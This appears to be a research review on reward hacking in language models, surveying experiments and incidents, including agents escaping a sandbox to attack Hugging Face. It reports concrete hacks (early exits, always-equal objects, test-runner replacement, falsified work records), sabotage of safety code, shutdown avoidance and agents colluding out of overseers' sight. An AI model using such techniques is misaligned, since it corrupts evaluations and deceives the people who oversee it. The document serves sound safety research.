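The trained model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In 7 of the 45, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts, so the training had an effect, but a very small one. Altering a checklist is also quite similar to altering reward code, so the model may have applied a trick it had already learned to a more serious setting. The result fits that explanation about as well as it fits a model searching for any way to increase its reward.

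Another team tested transfer in GPT-3.5 Turbo that year, using four sets of multiple-choice questions for training and four for testing. In one training set, the prompt listed the points the grader would give each answer, and a wrong answer sometimes got the most. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each question, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one. Its rate of reward hacking on the four unseen sets rose 2.6-fold on average. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point, on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, on a task where the model chose between a good program and one that merely passed the listed tests.

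The model's private reasoning also dealt more often with how its answer would be evaluated, as we would expect if it were increasingly searching for what the evaluation rewards. But the researchers told the model in the programming question that only the tests would count, so it could have chosen the worse program out of obedience. Hacking also spread more readily to tasks that resembled the training questions. When the researchers trained a model only on answers that agreed with users' opinions, hacking rose on every set except the programming and email tasks, which were the least like the training questions. Even training a model to imitate honest answers raised the rate of hacking in most settings. The researchers thought this might be because any further training can weaken a model's safeguards, or because the model got better at answering this kind of question.

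### Learning to hack from examples

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate over a thousand harmless examples of reward hacking. Each prompt contains a short writing or coding task and a description of how the grader will mark it. In one, the grader scores a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful", so the hacked answer repeats them many times. Later researchers often use these tasks as a test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) pairs each task with one hacked and one honest answer, so that a second model can judge which one a new answer resembles.

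The trained models hacked on new tasks. Given a choice of graders, they tended to choose less knowledgeable ones, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave high rewards. Neither behaviour was in the training examples, so this is some evidence of a more general tendency to seek high scores. GPT-4.1 also tried to avoid shutdown and wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, which suggests that its character changed, though not every model became misaligned in this way.

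However, the models were copying hacks that someone else had written. The experiment shows what models can learn from examples of cheating, but RL reinforces only what a model tries itself. Each prompt also revealed the scoring rule, so the models didn't have to discover it.

### From hacking tests to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used RL to train models on programming tasks from the company's real training environments, where three hacks would work. A program could exit with a success code before any test failed, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

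A model is unlikely to stumble on such hacks by itself, so the researchers first described them to the model, either in the prompt or through synthetic document finetuning. They then used RL to reward any attempt that passed the tests. Once the models had learned to hack, they did worse on all of the team's misalignment tests. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. In one test, a model working on code for AI safety research tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

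No test suite rewards a model for sabotaging safety research, so a change in how the model sees its own character explains this behavior better than a trick or a search does. The best evidence is that the misalignment largely disappeared when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still hacked, but hacking no longer implied anything bad about their character.

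Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, also found strong emergent misalignment after RL on exploitable tasks. They had first trained their models on documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The models' statements about hacking became favorable, but the models still became misaligned after RL. Inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment in the same setting. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change the model.

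Even a strong result of this kind is little evidence of a drive to win evaluations. A model that frames colleagues or helps criminals has become worse behaved in general, but it need not care about scores.

### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because the training environments and the models are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduces it with four open models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. The team used competition programming problems that a strong model seldom solved, and made the same three hacks possible. For comparison, they also trained models with the same RL but with the hacks disabled.

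With hints about the hacks in the prompt, every model learned to hack in most versions of the training, although the prompt also asked it not to. When the hints came from about 70,000 invented documents instead, both Olmo models learned to hack and both gpt-oss models failed to. The team then ran misalignment tests on the Olmo models, training each one twice. The share of misaligned answers was as follows:

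| Model and run | General questions | Questions about AI alignment | Chance to disrupt a monitor | Chance to frame a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

A model that frames a colleague in 65% of attempts but gives a bad answer to 2.5% of general questions hasn't acquired a generally bad character. Two runs of the same model could also differ a lot. The smaller Olmo model's overall rise in misalignment is uncertain because the comparison model also became slightly more misaligned without any hacking.

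Unlike Anthropic, the team found that the documents themselves caused some of the change, making two of the four models more misaligned before any RL. Hu and colleagues similarly found that training a model on text about reward hacking could make it hack. The team also had to replace the original judges, which had marked confused or garbled answers from small models as malicious. Misalignment rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

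One side finding bears on whether training taught the model a trick or changed its character. In some runs, the training penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Under a heavier penalty, the larger Olmo model hacked while its chain of thought still described an honest attempt at the problem, and it showed less misalignment. The team suspects that a model which hacks without thinking about it has only memorised the hack. The finding rests on a few runs, and the lower misalignment might only mean that the model had stopped writing down its motives.

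The team offers several explanations for its uneven results, including that three hacks are easy to memorise. It suggests that requiring many different hacks in training might favour general reward-seeking and, with it, more misalignment.

### Many hacks and almost no misalignment

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks with a much wider range of flaws. They gave the models no documents or hints about hacks. The tasks checked the work in different ways so that no single hack would always succeed.

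Both models learned to hack. They overwrote tests, read the expected answers and returned them, or did slow calculations before a timer started. They also found a way to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success, a nearly universal hack that the researchers had thought impossible. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" first, while Kimi never announced that it would cheat.

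The researchers then tested the models on tasks unlike those in training, including *School of Reward Hacks*, the impossible programming tasks of *ImpossibleBench* and a chess match against a strong engine. The trained models attempted to hack much more often than the original models, and succeeded more often. In another unseen task, a model could speed up its calculations by taking more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more and more as training went on, mainly by a method the designers hadn't expected. This is good evidence that the model had carried over more than a fixed trick.

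But the models didn't search very hard. They usually tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, even when it rested on a wrong guess about the scoring. In one maze task, a model could find the reward function in the computer's files and see how to game it. The model rarely looked, though it did exploit the function when it found the file. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a slight inclination to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever there was a reward to game. Instead, they found large gains on tasks that were similar to the training tasks or had obvious scoring, and weak gains elsewhere.

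After the training, the models scored near zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called reward hacking unsafe and completely unacceptable. The gpt-oss model briefly hacked less and then went back to it, with no sign of a wider change. But both original models did become misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of bad behaviour.

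This goes against the prediction that more varied hacks would bring more misalignment. Perhaps a model that repeatedly uses one hack learns "I am a cheat", while a model that needs many hacks learns them as separate skills. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this explanation but call it somewhat after the fact. They also suggest that documents about reward hacking lead a model to see the separate hacks as one trait with a bad reputation. But Anthropic's models also became misaligned without such documents when the prompt described the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov's RL may also have been too weak, and its slight penalty for length could have discouraged the models from exploring.

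One reader of the post reported that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding models for hacks had failed and had not been published. If so, published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

### Cheating on code and cheating in conversation

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. The model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on unseen programming problems whose tests contradicted the task, but only slightly on impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks and on *School of Reward Hacks*. Rates of the most extreme forms of emergent misalignment stayed near zero.

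Before this RL, the researchers had taught other copies of the model a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to hack programming tests, where the RL rewarded cheating, but the rule partly held on other tasks. On *School of Reward Hacks*, which consists mostly of short writing tasks, they hacked about half as often as the ordinary model did after the same RL.

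The researchers also tried rewarding the models for following the constitution during the hacking RL. They did this with conversational questions, which made up about a quarter of the training and included some about not gaming a metric. The models hacked the programming tests just as much. If a single attitude towards graders governed both kinds of task, rewarding honesty in conversation should have had some effect on the hacking. The result fits better with separate habits for code and conversation.

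### A new trick on a new task

The clearest case of one hack leading to a different one comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a number puzzle in two files. One file contained a set of numbers and a target, and the other checked the answer. A model could solve the puzzle by combining the numbers to reach the target, or cheat by editing either file so that the check passed.

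When the researchers trained eight models with RL alone, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then had other models first imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated unprompted in about 1.2% of them. After that, most of the larger models learned to cheat within 100 steps of RL. One cheated in 96% of its final attempts, nearly always by overwriting the check. A model that had learned to cheat through RL alone changed the puzzle's target instead, so the examples had taught a particular trick as well as a willingness to cheat.

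The researchers then tested three of the models on HumanEval, which consists of ordinary programming exercises. They showed each model up to three of the tests and hid the rest. A second model then judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to have cheated rose from 4% before any training to 41% after it, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after the model was trained to imitate the solutions, and reached 17% after RL.

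On HumanEval, the models mostly cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the score. That may be too strong, since both hacks are simple and both are in Python. Some of o4-mini's cheating also consisted of returning a fixed value, so hard-coding answers may not have been entirely new to the models.

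A further experiment makes it more likely that the cheating itself carried over. When the researchers penalised cheating on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval was 15% instead of 38%. Practice on puzzles without successful cheating would therefore account for only part of the rise.

EleutherAI tested transfer between hacks more directly, using programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. After training on some of the exploits, gpt-oss models used unfamiliar ones more often, whether or not they were asked to hack. Qwen models did so only when asked. They had learned how to find exploits without becoming more inclined to use them, so a high score on a test that invites hacking may reflect skill alone.

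*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment on how far models will go to find an exploit. Models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held the solution in a file. The designers set six levels of difficulty for finding the file, from in plain view to encrypted and buried deep in the file system. The rate of cheating fell with each level. Two of the five models cheated every time the file was in plain view and never when it was hidden. Some of the drop must reflect ability, but those two models clearly did not search for the file.

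Tricks can also spread without any training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, let models consult code that a hacking model had written for other problems. Claude Opus 4.7 used the doctored configuration file in 51.5% of its own solutions when given three examples of it, and in 84.9% when given ten. It copied a bare command to exit the program far less often, perhaps because the configuration file looks like a normal part of a project. GPT-5.5 copied either hack less than 1% of the time. A model that copies another model's file may not have reasoned about the grader, so cheating on an unfamiliar problem doesn't always mean that the model looked for a weakness.

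### Four exploitable games

In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research compared more varied flaws. The models trained with RL on four games that could each be won dishonestly. In one, a model could win by behaving safely only when a prompt's style suggested a test. In another, it graded its own answers and faced occasional audits. The third scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text, and the fourth stored the model's score in a field it could edit.

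The models often learned to exploit the flaw, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed level or improved. The team also tested whether a model that had mastered one exploit would use another straight away or learn it faster. The paper's summary describes transfer between the games as "structured but limited". IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* makes the stronger claim that the exploits behave like general skills. The paper's own description is safer to rely on. It supports the view that the models learned something broader than four separate tricks, since copying words from a text has little in common with editing a score, but not that they learned a way of finding exploits that works in every task.

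### Hacking without any training on the task

In the experiments described so far, a model learned to cheat and was then tested on something new. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) instead tested models on tasks they had not been specifically trained on. It used text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. The model moves around a grid and collects a visible score, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The prompt didn't explain the goal or the scoring.

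| Task | Model | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao take the gaps in the first two rows as evidence that models game their scores without being taught to, but the details leave room for doubt. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut brings a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. A reward-seeking model would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, but the models took it in both cases.

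In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow to collect points repeatedly, like the boat that circled its targets. It scored lower than the Qwen model that completed laps as intended, so the loop was a poor way to seek reward and looks more like a failure to understand the course. Telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, so ambiguity about the task caused some of the trouble. That model still scored well below the one that had worked out the task without being told.

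Misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour. In the last row, the model walked onto the tile that shuts it down because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. This earned it a high hidden score, which is meant to show that the model doesn't resist being switched off.

The researchers then trained smaller Qwen models on four of the tasks with RL. Before training, these models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores, with no such gap between them. Afterwards, models of two sizes earned about 22 visible points in Boat Race by going back and forth, with a hidden score near zero. Honest laps would have raised both scores, but the models never tried one during training. Finer-grained rewards and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix similar failures in the other tasks. RL had reinforced the first behavior that earned reward, which is how a model learns a trick. A model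 with a real drive for the score would have had good reason to keep looking for a better strategy. The researchers tested the trained models on the same kind of task, so this part of the study doesn't show whether cheating spreads to other tasks.

### What sound graders would teach

Nearly all of this training used graders with deliberate flaws, often in every task. Real benchmarks have flaws too, but cheating earns reward on only some of their tasks. The experiments therefore show what can happen when training rewards cheating, but not what a model would learn from benchmarks that mostly reward honest work.

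In *Countdown-Code*, a flaw in the grader was not enough to teach most models to exploit it. Six of the eight models trained directly with RL got better at the puzzle and did not tamper with the files, although cheating would have earned reward. When Khalifa and colleagues removed o4-mini's few dishonest solutions before training Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout RL and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles properly.

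RL can have side effects even when it doesn't involve cheating. One of the constitution-trained models of Khursheed and colleagues lied more often on an honesty test after the hacking RL, but it also lied more often after RL on ordinary bug fixes, so the cheating may not have caused the increase.

Researchers could test whether benchmarks with sound graders teach models to look for weaknesses by training two copies of a model on the same varied tasks, one with sound graders and one with flawed ones. They would then test both copies and the original model on new tasks with unfamiliar flaws, and in conversations with nothing to win. The UK institute ran half of this design when it did RL with the hacks disabled, but it compared misalignment, not cheating on new tasks. If the copy trained with sound graders cheated more than the original model in ways it had never practised, training on scored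 tasks would be enough to teach models to look for weaknesses. If only the other copy did, the flawed graders would be the cause, and developers could prevent much of the problem by fixing them.

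## How far frontier models have gone to pass tests

The strongest models cheat not only in experiments with deliberately flawed graders but also on tests whose designers tried to prevent cheating. In 2026, one of these models cheated so often that its evaluators couldn't settle on a score.

### Three estimates for one model

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on what it did with those attempts:

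| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have tried to cheat every time it did them. Long tasks tend to be hard, and the model may have resorted to cheating when honest work was failing.

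METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art, which makes the highest figure especially doubtful. It also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol's record cheating rate could therefore be quite different on other tasks or with other instructions.

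### Cheating in the UK institute's cyber tests

GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must hack a simulated system, within stated limits, to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second model checked the record of each attempt for actions outside those limits.

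Every model tried to cheat in some attempts. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each OpenAI model made only 475 attempts, so chance could explain the differences among those three. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cheating.

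The institute found no clear link between how capable a model is and how much it cheats. It concluded that the details of a model's training, including its safety training, matter a great deal. That inference is reasonable, but results from five models from two companies can't show which details matter.

It is hard to tell from the models' own accounts why they cheated. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Often the chain of thought didn't discuss the cheating, as one might expect if it were a habit, but Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write and rarely wrote any at that point. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it, so misunderstanding can't explain all of the cheating.

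In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a UK evaluation in which agents based on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. One model went much further than the rest. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that no one could solve it, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

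### The Hugging Face incident

The most extreme known case also began with tasks that probably had no solution. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must build a working attack on a program with a known vulnerability. As in the AISI tests, a flag serves as proof of success. OpenAI ran the tests in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents escaped these environments and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

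Two reports describe what happened. One is OpenAI's technical report, which draws on the company's own records of training and testing. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

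OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task. They weren't supposed to communicate with each other, but about 1,200 of them left messages for each other on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

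The instructions told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability and said that any other approach would fail. The investigators found no case where an agent decided that the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and many where an agent wrote that it wasn't. Confusion about what OpenAI wanted therefore doesn't explain the attack well, though it may explain the cheating in some simpler experiments.

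### Trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist

Within hours of the first message on the main board, the agents found a general way to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. They would have passed if they had submitted those flags, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag.

But the agents didn't know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, since the scorer might detect where the flag first appeared. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Over the next few days, hundreds of agents worked on ways to make a cheat look legitimate by replacing the program they were meant to attack, falsifying the record or interfering with the scoring.

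This incident is some of the best evidence of reward-seeking in a frontier model. An agent with only a habit of grabbing the answer would have submitted the flag as soon as it had one. These agents believed the grader required more than the flag, so they held back a cheat that would have worked. As with the grader gap in o3, the behaviour followed a belief about the grader, but here the belief was false and nobody had tried to instil it. The incident has no comparison group of agents that believed the flag alone was enough.

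The agents also aimed their deception at the scorer. In at least 20% of the investigators' records, the agent showed clear interest in tampering with the account of its own actions, and about 7% contained some faked output. All the fakes that the investigators noticed were small, obvious trials. In the cases they saw, the stated purpose of the tampering was always to fool the automatic scorer. Agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and they described their plans openly in the chain of thought. A scheming model would have more reason to hide things from OpenAI's staff than from a benchmark's scorer, so this is some evidence against scheming.

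The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of it. They found no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Evidence that agents didn't try to deceive people is the most vulnerable to this problem.

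### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The two reports differ over the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR says they seemed to be looking for information about the scorer more than for answers, since many were already sure their task was impossible.

METR's view rests partly on an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled each agent's reasons, and an agent could have several:

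| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators say the two reasons are hard to separate, because an agent might read another's record to learn how the scorer had treated it. They also didn't have time to check the model's labels in detail.

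Looking up answers is a common form of cheating that a model could have learned as a habit. Investigating how an unfamiliar scorer works to find out what it will accept is much closer to a drive to win evaluations. But the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and many hoped only to find something useful and share it.

### Impossible tasks and persistence

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of them (22%) have never been solved by any model in its internal evaluations. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed.

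OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when their task was harder or they reasoned more. It had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get. The report describes the incident as an outlier that arose from impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents.

On this account, the agents never gave up, and after days of failure only improper methods were left. This explains well why they used those methods mostly on the unsolved tasks. But a reward-seeking model would show the same pattern, because it can get a high score through honest work on a task it can solve.

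The agents' behavior after they decided that a task was impossible is more informative. Many kept working, but now to pass the test rather than do the task, and tried to build something that would look like a real attack to the scorer. An agent determined only to do the task could have kept looking for a real attack or reported that there wasn't one.

That shift could come from persistence rather than from wanting a score for its own sake. ExploitGym gave no credit for showing that a task couldn't be done, so an agent trained never to stop without a result had no other way to get one. Researchers could separate the two motives by rerunning the unsolved tasks with full marks for a sound argument that the task is impossible. A reward-seeking agent should write the argument and stop, while one that is only persistent should keep trying to solve the task.

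### Habits that training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found precedents for much of what happened in July. Cheating had become more common over the training runs. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

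Some of the cheating was more elaborate. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular last-updated time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and OpenAI says it was especially common when tools an agent expected were missing or broken.

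The message board had precedents in training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this taught some agents to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The research model had also trained during a period when agents were already leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet without permission.

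So a model could already have had separate habits of looking up answers, probing its surroundings when blocked, and asking other agents for help before it was tested on ExploitGym. Each habit had earned reward, and together they explain much of the incident without any general drive. This combination is the kludge that Mallen and Shlegeris describe.

The habits explain less well why agents held back a cheat that worked. OpenAI's report gives no example of training that rewarded an agent for hiding how it got an answer. Such training may have occurred, since some graders do read the record of a model's work. But the agents got their idea of this particular scorer from a research paper and their instructions, then planned in detail around the rules they thought it used. A habit broad enough to explain that, such as "find out what the scorer checks and satisfy it", would itself be reward-seeking.

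### The influence of other agents

The agent that started the main message board had already concluded that its task was impossible when it posted its first message, which asked for ideas. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Messages therefore can't explain why the agents began to cheat, but they largely explain how so many came to attack an outside company. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

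One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited the impossibility of the task and the example of other agents as reasons, and didn't mention a score. A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

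Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how strongly one agent's cheating affects others in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

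Reward-seeking could produce that rise, because an accepted cheat shows agents what the grader will accept. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which makes little sense for an agent that wants to pass, so imitation seems to be a large part of the effect. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

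Some ExploitGym agents gave up their own chance of passing. Coordinating agents recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might show the others how the scorer worked. An agent that cares only about the reward for its own episode would have no reason to volunteer unless it thought its score was already lost, as many did. One with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which expected its own flag to pass, cancelled a similar experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its task was too high.

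Both of those decisions fit reward-seeking quite well, but much of the other cooperation doesn't. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw none try to exploit others' work without contributing. Some agents wrote about fairness, or about obeying the collective. The agents may have been following a learned habit of teamwork, or treating messages from other agents as instructions. They may also have cared about passing the benchmark as a group, which would be a strange but possible form of a drive to win evaluations.

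The investigation examined only agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Nobody has published a similar analysis of the rest, including those that failed an impossible task and then stopped. The agents most interested in the scorer may have been the most likely to find the board, so their motives may not be typical of the model.

Instructions also made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that its coding customers get, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. With this setup, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of what it was with the sparse prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. Whatever drove the agents therefore depended heavily on the setup, and these experiments don't establish how the same models behave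 in everyday use.

### Why cheating rates differ so much

By December 2026, the newest models from some companies seldom cheated on at least one broad test. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data. The figures below for OpenAI's models and Gemini 4 come from the tracker. The others come from a Ukrainian news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

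| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so heavy training on scored tasks evidently doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which supports AISI's conclusion that developers' specific training choices have a large effect. Those choices could include how quickly they repair faulty graders, how heavily they penalise cheating and which version of a model they release.

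The companies don't publish enough about their training to show which of these matters most. They also don't say how much RL each model received, so the spread can't show whether more scored training leads to more cheating among otherwise similar models. Ability may also play a part, since a stronger model can finish more of the tasks honestly.

The table also doesn't rank how strongly each model is driven to win. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been trying to satisfy a grader by any means, but it could just as easily have been careless.

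A low rate is ambiguous too, because a reward-seeking model may work honestly only because it expects the grader to catch cheating, as in the sorting example. In June, METR said it found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of trouble, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan's results don't show that this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a count of detected cheating can't rule it out.

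The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from a warning that such cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. The warning is most plausible if one general motive drives the behaviour in both cases. If a model has separate habits for separate settings, as Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest, its behaviour on small office-style tasks may be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

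Gray Swan's figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so they don't show how the cheating was spread across scenarios, which is the detail that would help most here. A model could reach 8.0% by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, which would suggest a couple of narrow habits or two badly worded tasks. It could also get there by cheating about one time in twelve in every scenario, which is what a weak but general tendency would look like. In that case, it would be worth testing whether the model's cheating changed when its beliefs about the grader did.

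## Whether models chase scores only when a task looks graded

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't settle on a score for it. Yet many programmers use it every day and find it helpful. If it cheated that often on every task, it would be close to useless, because users would have to check all its work for tricks. Any account of what scored training does to a model has to explain both the cheating in tests and the usefulness in daily work.

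In 2026, a blogger who uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost daily described this puzzle and proposed a solution. The blogger couldn't recall seeing the model cheat. Much of the work was discussion of software design, which has no hidden answer key. A model that mistook the discussion for a test could still have searched for an answer key online, but this one didn't. When the blogger asked for ordinary code, the model wrote it and didn't change the existing tests, even those that were no longer useful. The company's misuse filters rarely interrupted this work, so the filters probably weren't hiding attempts to cheat.

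### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

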